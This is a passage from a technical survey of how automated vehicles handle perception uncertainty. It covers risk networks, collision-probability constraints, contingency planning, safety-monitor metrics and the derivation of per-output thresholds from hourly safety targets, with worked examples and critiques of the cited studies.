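*SINADRA* (Jan Reich and Mario Trapp, 2020), the risk-assessment method mentioned earlier, is probabilistic and uses a Bayesian network. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) point out that other methods typically predict what road users will do from their observed movement. SINADRA also uses knowledge about what causes their behavior, such as a bus stop that gives people a reason to cross.

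In such a network, each node represents an uncertain fact, and a table gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Suppose the 30% detection is now on the pavement. Near a bus stop, a person might have a 20% chance of stepping into the road, and the car might then have a 50% chance of hitting them if it keeps its speed. The accident probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%. If the person is behind a fence and the chance of stepping out is only 0.1%, the accident probability is 0.015%, which is 200 times lower even though the perception uncertainty is the same.

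Groß and colleagues suggest using perception uncertainty as an input to the network, which then covers both what other people may do and what the car may have misperceived. The network can also represent shared causes, such as darkness, which can make the detector more likely to be wrong and a pedestrian more likely to misjudge the car's speed.

The weak point is the source of the probabilities. The tables cover many combinations of causes, and engineers will have accident data for few of them. The other probabilities depend on expert judgement or simplifying assumptions, and the resulting 3% is a best estimate without a confidence level. SINADRA was designed to be assurable, but an assessor still has to accept the numbers in the tables.

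Risk-based designs have begun to reach real vehicles. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) designed a risk-based architecture to address the most common kinds of collision between cars and pedestrians, and validated it experimentally.

### Planning under a limit on collision probability

A planner can also treat risk as a constraint, looking for the best path among those whose collision probability stays below a limit. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, build this constraint into model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again.

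For each future step, their system predicts another vehicle's position as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, or as a mixture of several such distributions. The vehicle's position o lies with probability p inside the ellipse

(o − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − μ) ≤ β, with β = −2 ln(1 − p)

The planner enlarges this ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps the centre of its own vehicle outside the enlarged ellipse. If each car is 2 metres wide and the sideways standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the centres of two cars side by side must stay 3.2 metres apart for p = 95% and 4.4 metres apart for p = 99.999%.

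The guarantee holds, but a smaller region would also provide it, contrary to what Shah and colleagues state. At the edge of the region for p = 95%, all the positions that would cause a collision lie beyond a straight line 2.45 standard deviations from the mean. The probability that the other vehicle is beyond that line is only 0.7%, about a seventh of the planner's 5% limit.

This caution quickly disappears if the predicted spread is too small. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the vehicle lies outside the 95% ellipse 47% of the time. The limit also applies to only one time step and one road user. A plan with ten steps and five other vehicles has 50 such constraints, and in the worst case the total risk is the sum of their individual risks.

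A limit on collision probability is also a problem when a detected pedestrian may not exist. A 1% limit would allow the car to drive at full speed through a spot where there is a 0.9% chance that someone is standing. The limit must therefore be very low, which again requires very reliable estimates of small probabilities.

### Keeping a safe branch open

The car in the example can wait to decide whether the pedestrian is real, as long as it can still stop when it finds out. Contingency planning builds on this idea. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and distinguishes reactive methods, which respond after the system recognises a problem, from proactive methods, which prepare for several outcomes beforehand.

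A proactive planner computes a tree of plans. All the branches share a first part, the trunk, because the car cannot yet tell the possible outcomes apart. The plans separate at the branching time, when it can. In the example, one branch continues along the road and the other stops before the pedestrian. As in PURSS, every branch must be safe in its own world, but the car does not have to follow a single plan to the end that suits every world.

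Gentle braking is such a trunk. If the car keeps its speed for the full second, the stopping branch is no longer possible. Braking at 0.7 m/s² would be just enough to keep it possible, and braking at 3 m/s² leaves the 3 metres in the table. The 30% usually affects only how heavily the planner weights each branch. The stopping branch has to remain possible even if the pedestrian's probability is 1%.

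A reactive design fails here if the car recognises the pedestrian only after entering a state from which no control action can prevent a failure. Zheng and colleagues call the set of these states the inevitable failure set.

Choosing the branching time is difficult. If it is set too early, the car may reach the branching point before there is enough information to pick the right branch. If it is set too late, the car must drive cautiously for longer. Some planners calculate the last moment at which every branch is still safe, and others optimise the branching time together with the path.

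A threshold also reappears at the branching point, where Zheng and colleagues mention treating an outcome as settled once its probability exceeds, for example, 95%. That may be reasonable for another driver's lane change if the car can still correct its plan, but for a pedestrian it would mean discarding the stopping branch when the chance that someone is there could still be nearly 5%. The guarantee also covers only the outcomes in the tree, so accounting for a pedestrian that perception missed requires a branch based on something else, such as a blocked view.

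### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues leave the existing controller unchanged and correct its input. Their method infers all the states that could have produced the current observation, selects the riskiest and gives it to the controller as if it were the true state.

It starts from a perception contract M, which gives for each true state x the set M(x) of observations that perception may produce. At runtime the true state is unknown, so the method uses the contract in reverse:

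M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

If the detector reports the vehicle ahead at 30 metres, M⁻¹ might contain every distance from 22 to 35 metres. The controller then acts as though the distance were 22 metres.

The theorem behind the method concerns an invariant set R, a set of safe states that the car can always remain in with suitable control. The proof has four steps:

1. The true state x is in R, and the inferred set contains it.
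2. The method picks the riskiest state x̂ that is in both the inferred set and R, so x̂ is at least as risky as x.
3. The controller is safe with perfect perception, so its action for x̂ would keep a car in state x̂ inside R.
4. By assumption, an action that keeps a riskier state in R also keeps a less risky one in R. The car therefore stays in R, and the argument repeats at the next step.

The team approximated the inferred set with a small Bayesian neural network, trained on data from three hours of simulated driving. It then tested a system for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which used YOLOv8n to find the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find the lane. The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

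With perfect perception, the car drove safely in all 54 scenarios. With ordinary perception, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios and in none of the nine clear-weather ones. The correction made 33 of the 45 (73%) safe and kept the nine clear-weather scenarios safe. Those 33 drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception, and the clear-weather drives took about 2.6% longer, so the delay hardly depended on whether the correction was needed. The study does not compare the method with a simpler precaution, such as driving more slowly in fog.

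Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to moments when the true state fell outside the inferred set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, only about one drive in a hundred would go 50 observations without one. Misses probably cluster, which would leave more drives without any, but many of the rescued drives likely had some too. If so, the theorem did not cover those drives either, and the misses alone do not explain why some drives failed and others succeeded.

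The correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. The three controllers used the same speed control and differed only in steering, so steering must have played a part in the failures.

Steering is also where the assumption in step 4 is weakest. Distances to the vehicle ahead can be ordered by risk, because braking that is sufficient at 22 metres is also sufficient at 30, but sideways positions have no such order. Suppose the inferred set runs from 1 metre left of the lane centre to 1 metre right of it. Both ends are equally risky, but they need opposite steering. If the method selects the right-hand state, the controller steers left, and a car that is actually on the left moves closer to the edge.

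The assumption can hold near the centre of the lane, where one small correction may leave the car in its lane whichever side it is on. It fails near the edges, where the correction matters most. Combining several risks into one number causes a similar problem. If the riskiest state has a short gap and a centred car, the controller brakes but does not correct a possible sideways error. Checking each action against every state in the set, as PURSS does, would avoid both problems but takes more computation.

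### Computation and verification

Planning with uncertainty is most useful when different dangers require different actions. With only one possible pedestrian, a simple rule of braking gently for scores between 5% and 50% would have produced the same action as the planner. No short list of rules covers a possible pedestrian ahead, a cyclist alongside and a lorry close behind, because the best action depends on all three.

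The number of combinations also makes the computation heavy. Ten possible pedestrians, each real or not, produce 1,024 worlds. According to Zheng and colleagues, recent contingency planners need only tens of milliseconds in dense traffic, but this speed depends on keeping the tree small, and leaving out branches can remove an important one. The planner of Shah and colleagues has to solve a non-convex problem, so the solver may settle on a poor plan or find none. They report that it worked in practice, but that does not guarantee that a safe plan will be ready in time.

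A few test cases are enough for an uncertainty supervisor, but no small set is enough for a planner, because its output depends on every object, probability and cost weight at once. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect future designs to combine a proactive planner with a reactive filter that checks each action shortly before the car carries it out. Engineers can do most of the filter's calculations in advance, but exact methods become impractical at about five state variables.

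With the filter, engineers don't have to verify the whole planner, but the filter, like the planner, needs correct information about the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues call this a verification gap. Formal guarantees for vehicle motion assume that perception errors stay within known limits, while designs for handling unfamiliar objects and scenes are checked mainly by testing.

### Closed-loop tests from 2025 and 2026

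In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it encounters next, so an error can grow or correct itself. Shah and colleagues ran such a test on nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded traffic. They tested their planner with each of two nearly identical motion predictors, only one of which was designed to use the detector's class probabilities, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. They report that the system with this predictor generalised better to complex scenarios.

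That predictor was also more accurate on another dataset, which provides class probabilities. The best of its five predictions over three seconds was off by 0.63 metres on average, compared with 0.72 metres for the other predictor. But nuPlan has no class uncertainty, according to the paper, so the better driving cannot come from class probabilities received during the test. It may come from how the two predictors were trained.

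*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, with a discouraging result. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program had to follow other vehicles for 150 metres in a simulator without hitting them, and was rewarded for speed. At random intervals, the researchers removed vehicles from its view. One version was told exactly which vehicles were missing, which is more than any real estimator could provide.

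| Mixed test with vehicles disappearing | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Trials finished | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance to the vehicle ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |

The paper concludes that the informed version adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. It did adapt, but it finished fewer trials than the other version in all five test conditions, including the one with perfect perception. Its trials were shorter partly because collisions ended some of them early. It probably finished fewer because it used the information to gain speed, which the reward favoured. The test apparently compares one training run of each version, so chance in training may explain part of the difference.

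Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, describe a car that uses uncertainty to decide when to seek more information. It can query a large vision-language model in the cloud about an unclear object, but the answer takes time. To decide whether to query the model, the system generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each and estimates how much identifying the true version would improve the plan. It does not query the model about an unclear object far from the car's path, because the answer would not change the plan.

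In simulation, the method halved unnecessary cloud requests compared with sending requests at fixed intervals, and raised the share of successful drives by more than 6%. With moving obstacles, it cut driving time by up to 26%. Fixed intervals are a weak baseline, so these figures do not show how much better the method is than sending a request whenever perception is uncertain.

Current research still uses planners that receive no uncertainty estimates. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026), two planners received only detections above a fixed score. Adapting the detectors to new vehicles was enough to make one planner succeed more often with all three detectors tested, mainly because it had fewer collisions. With perfect knowledge of the objects in camera view, that planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in only 56.8%. Better uncertainty estimates could have prevented few of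 the second planner's failures, because most of them happened even with this perfect knowledge.

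## Measuring safety gained against service lost, and justifying a threshold

An uncertainty supervisor makes a platoon take up more road space, a fallback slows a car down, and a cautious planner makes its trip longer. To compare such different designs, engineers need one measure of the remaining danger and another of the lost service. Neither measure is enough alone, because a car can avoid hitting anyone by never moving, or stay available all the time by trusting every output.

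### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a system uses every output whose confidence is above a threshold and goes to a fallback for the rest. The remaining error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but used, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share of all outputs that are right and used.

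Suppose 500 of a detector's 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a monitor rejects 400 of them along with 900 correct outputs.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 8,600 | 100 |
| Rejected | 900 | 400 |

The remaining error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the remaining accuracy rate from 95% to 86%. Both are shares of all 10,000 outputs. Among the 8,700 outputs in use, the error rate is 1.15%. A monitor has to do better than rejecting 1,300 outputs at random, which would also lower the remaining error rate, to 4.35%, and would lower the remaining accuracy rate to 82.65%.

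Henne and colleagues compared five confidence estimates on three sets of small images. An ensemble of seven networks gave the best results overall. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, the remaining error can fall from almost 12% to 2% if designers accept a remaining accuracy of 75%. This loses about 1.3 right outputs for each error removed, compared with 2.25 in the example above. On German traffic signs, some of the methods kept a remaining accuracy above 80% with a remaining error below 0.1%, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

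The second-best method on CIFAR-10 needs only one pass per image. The network has an extra output c between 0 and 1, and during training the algorithm mixes its prediction p with the correct answer y:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

A low c therefore gives the network a hint, but it also increases the loss through a penalty of −ln c. The network learns to output a high c only for inputs it is likely to predict correctly without the hint.

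Both rates count every error as equally dangerous, and they assume that the fallback is safe whenever the system needs it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score what happens after an output. A safety return S adds up how safe each later moment of the drive is, and a mission return M adds up the progress made. Three measures then compare the model alone, the model with its monitor, and a perfect model:

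safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S of model alone)

residual hazard = average of (S of perfect model − S with monitor)

availability cost = average of (M of model alone − M with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest scoring, each wrong output that the system uses subtracts one point of safety, and each correct output that the monitor rejects subtracts one point of progress. With this scoring, the example above has a safety gain of 4%, a residual hazard of 1% and an availability cost of 9%.

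Designers can also weight the outcomes, for example by counting a stop sign read as a speed limit of 30 as worse than a 30 read as a 20. They can measure progress in travel time, which also covers designs that widen a gap or slow down instead of rejecting outputs. The safety gain can be negative if the monitor's interventions cause more harm than they prevent. The weights are a judgement, and the results can depend heavily on them.

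Guerin and colleagues show this by scoring the same monitors in two ways:

| Application | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | Errors per image | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |
| Emergency landing of a drone | Unsafe candidate sites | 80.5% | 19.5% | – |
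| Emergency landing of a drone | Safety of the chosen site | 10.8% | 21.2% | – |

In the first application, a simulated pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the image's contrast and looks for boxes that appear too suddenly to be plausible, and it stops the car at any anomaly. The team ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. When scored per image, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little loss of service. But it prevented only half of the accidents, about four out of eight, and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

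The 80% partly reflects the rules of the test. A stop ended the run, and the test counted every later frame as lost, so one early false alarm could lose almost the whole drive. A real car would set off again. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes emergency braking look more effective than it is.

The drone's monitor re-examines each candidate landing site at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a road or a building. If no site is left, the drone opens its parachute where it is. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored by candidate sites, but only 34% when scored by where the drone would come down. A wrongly rejected site can force the drone to land somewhere worse.

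In a third test, on small photographs with altered brightness, one monitor had a safety gain of 7.4%, a residual hazard of 25.1% and an availability cost of 15.4%. It therefore rejected 22.8% of the images (7.4% plus 15.4%), and 32.5% of those were errors. The error rate across all images was also 32.5%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have worked as well, so a positive safety gain does not show that a monitor can recognise errors.

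All three measures also depend on the mix of conditions in the test. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the monitor based on image statistics had an availability cost of 15% on ordinary images and 59% in medium artificial fog. The higher figure may be acceptable at an airport with little fog. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

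### Errors that matter to the vehicle

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. If the car underestimates the danger from a vehicle ahead, this means

perceived distance > required distance > true distance

where the required distance comes from the RSS rules. With a required distance of 50 metres, perceiving a vehicle at 80 metres instead of 60 changes nothing. Perceiving it at 55 metres instead of 45 is a smaller error, but it stops the car from braking when it should.

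A relevant error leads to a collision only in a dangerous traffic situation. Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of severe misses by the share of driving time spent in such situations. They took this share from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous situations within it |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
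| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. The multiplication assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. This assumption is doubtful in heavy traffic on a wet road, where vehicles are close together and spray hides them.

Oboril and colleagues then applied the model to a lidar detector, using 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a new situation, which gives 12.1 misses per hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead of 17 would give a collision every 2.3 hours. Neither figure describes a real product, because the detector was academic and the calculation treats every vehicle ahead as stationary. But counting events instead of frames changes the result almost sixfold, and they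 list error duration as something their model still has to include.

A series of small errors can also matter more than the error in any single frame. In an example from *The missing link*, a car's detector repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position slightly wrong. The car can then misjudge the vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it.

Unnecessary braking is dangerous too, though a short false alarm rarely causes a severe collision on a motorway. Oboril and colleagues calculated that if a car at 130 km/h brakes hard because of a one-second false alarm, a severe collision follows only if the next vehicle is less than 20 metres behind. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car whose detections came and went between frames rapidly alternated between braking and accelerating in 52% of runs. A monitor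 that rejects every second frame could well have the same effect.

### Closed-loop tests and perception error models

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that comparing detections with ground truth cannot reveal which errors would trigger a safety-critical response. Closed-loop tests can reveal these errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. This comparison works for any design, including planners that never reject an output.

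*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes such a test for comparing ways of running a detector. Each version drives 155 simulated routes three times, with different traffic each time. The test counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. A program that ignores other road users sets the steering and target speed, so only the braking depends on perception. This isolates the effect of perception errors but excludes situations where the car would have to swerve. The simulator also applies each braking command in the same simulation step, so processing delays do not affect the results. Even 465 drives without a collision would only establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the collision probability is below 1.5% per drive.

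Simulating realistic camera and lidar signals takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model avoids this by taking the true positions of all objects from the simulator and adding errors to them:

perceived world = true world + error

The planner then drives using the perceived world. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* lets the errors depend on time, on where an object is relative to the car, and on conditions such as light or fog. For missed detections it uses a chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". If a is the probability of going from detected to missed in the next frame, and b the probability of going back, then

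share of frames missed = a / (a + b)

average length of a gap = 1 / b frames

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the model misses 10% of frames and an average gap lasts 1.1 frames. With a = 0.0056 and b = 0.05, it also misses 10%, but an average gap lasts 20 frames, or two seconds at ten frames per second. The two detectors would get the same per-image score.

Long gaps in detection were the main danger in the paper's car-following tests, described earlier, but not in its test with a pedestrian crossing the road. In that test, the simulated perception system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, the driving software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that they would cross and did not brake. The perception system would still have had a perfect score on a measure of missed detections.

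Another test placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road and varied the error in the pedestrian's perceived position. The errors made no difference, because the planner caused the car to fail even with perfect perception. A closed-loop result therefore describes a particular combination of perception and planner, and a monitor that prevents many accidents with one planner may prevent few with another. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), accident risk depends mostly on the failure rate of the driving policy and little on perception failures, largely because the model assumes that perception failures are rare.

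The models in these tests were written by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) instead fitted theirs to data, using the open-source driving software Apollo and the nuScenes dataset, and compared camera, lidar and combined set-ups. A fitted model can only reproduce the kinds of error in its data, and it may distribute them wrongly among pedestrians. If a detector misses one pedestrian in ten because of dark clothes, a model that ignores clothing will occasionally miss each pedestrian. The simulated car will then usually see everyone in time, while a real car might not see the person in dark clothes at all.

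### Comparing architectures before building them

*Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) proposes a design-stage comparison called MUDD (Modeling Uncertainty During Design). MUDD turns an architecture into a Bayesian network in which each component has either low or high uncertainty. Experts can estimate the probabilities in the network's tables, or engineers can measure them on prototypes.

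Serban and colleagues compared two designs for a driving system that detects objects, estimates depth and labels every pixel of the camera image. One design uses a shared base network for all three tasks, so a gap in its training affects all of them. The other uses three separate networks. They trained both on street scenes and measured how often each task was uncertain. If noise in the scene affects depth estimation and there are no other problems, the depth estimate has a 76% probability of being uncertain in the shared design and 51% in the separate one.

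When noise affected depth estimation, planning was about 10% less likely to be uncertain with separate networks than with the shared design. The team then varied the probability that such noise makes the depth estimate uncertain. Separate networks were better until that probability reached about 0.7, after which the shared design was better. When the team also raised all the epistemic uncertainties, the shared design became better at a lower probability. They recommend separate networks for places with few surprises, such as a warehouse.

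This result depends heavily on how the tables were filled in. In the separate design, the probability that planning is uncertain is about one third if one task is uncertain, two thirds if two are, and 100% if all three are. These round steps look more like an assumption than a measurement. In the shared design, depth affects planning only through the pixel labels, which helps explain why that design performs better when depth is very uncertain.

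The boundary between low and high uncertainty is also unreliable, because the team set it at the lowest uncertainty of any misclassified test example, and a single confident error could move it. "High" may therefore mean something different in each design. MUDD also estimates how often planning would be uncertain, not how often the car would crash. Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot represent how braking changes what the car sees next. The method can help discard weak designs early, but it cannot justify a threshold.

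### Where a safety target comes from

Oboril and colleagues base their safety target on the accident rate of human drivers. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres driven, or about one per 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. They consider 10 to 100 times safer a good target for an automated vehicle, which means at most one collision in 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours. If one collision occurs for every five severe misses, as they assume, the 10⁶-hour target allows at most one severe miss in about 200,000 hours.

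Manufacturers have to show safety under two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which includes hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

According to Dario and colleagues, the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, defines the operational design domain for the learned component, not only for the whole aircraft. They say EASA recommends training data that represent this domain, and they cite the paper as support for monitors that detect out-of-distribution inputs.

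### From an hourly target to a threshold

An hourly target cannot be compared directly with u, which applies to a single output. At ten outputs per second, a car produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If each has u = 10⁻⁵ and the errors are independent, there could be 0.36 errors an hour, or one every 2.8 hours. If errors instead come in runs of 50, there could be one run every 139 hours at the same u. But each run lasts five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres.

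The conversion needs two more quantities, the average length of a run and the share of runs that end in a collision:

collisions per hour = (outputs per hour × u / run length) × share of runs that end in a collision

The next table uses a collision probability of one in a million for each isolated error, on the assumption that a tracker bridges almost all of them. For each long run of errors it uses one in five, which is close to the motorway figure above.

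| | Single errors | Runs of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour at u = 10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 0.0072 |
| Duration of each failure | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| Share that end in a collision | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Collisions per hour | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Largest u for 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

A threshold of 10⁻⁵ meets the target when errors occur singly, but when they come in long runs, the collision rate is about 1,400 times too high. The acceptable u differs by a factor of 4,000 between the columns, even though the vehicle, the target and the error rate per output are the same.

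The frame rate causes a similar problem. If errors are independent, raising the rate from 10 to 30 outputs per second triples the expected number of errors to 1.08 an hour. But if dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian for five seconds, the faster camera produces 150 wrong outputs instead of 50 during the same failure. Designers therefore cannot reuse a per-output threshold on another camera without checking how long errors last.

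The threshold is the maximum u for accepted outputs, and most of them may have a much lower u. If the bounds hold, the true collision rate can therefore be lower than the table suggests.

To derive a threshold soundly, engineers start with the hourly target and set aside a share for other causes, such as brake failures. They then measure how long errors last in recorded drives, separately for conditions such as rain, and use closed-loop tests to estimate how often a run of errors of that length ends in a collision. The resulting threshold may be impossible to verify. Showing with 99.9% confidence that u is below 6.9 × 10⁻⁹, for example, takes about a billion independent error-free cases. A second sensor or an emergency-braking function then has to provide part of the risk reduction, and engineers need evidence that it does not fail together with the first sensor.

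A threshold can also be too strict. Let h be the probability that a wrong output leads to harm if the system uses it, and r the probability that rejecting an output leads to harm, for example through sudden braking. Rejecting is safer only if

u × h > r

If h is 1% and r is one in ten million, the break-even point is u = 10⁻⁵. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the car would brake for many outputs that would be safer to use. Because u is an upper bound, the true break-even point may be higher. If the car responds only by slowly widening a gap, r is close to zero, and how strict the threshold can be depends mainly on how much service the operator can accept losing.
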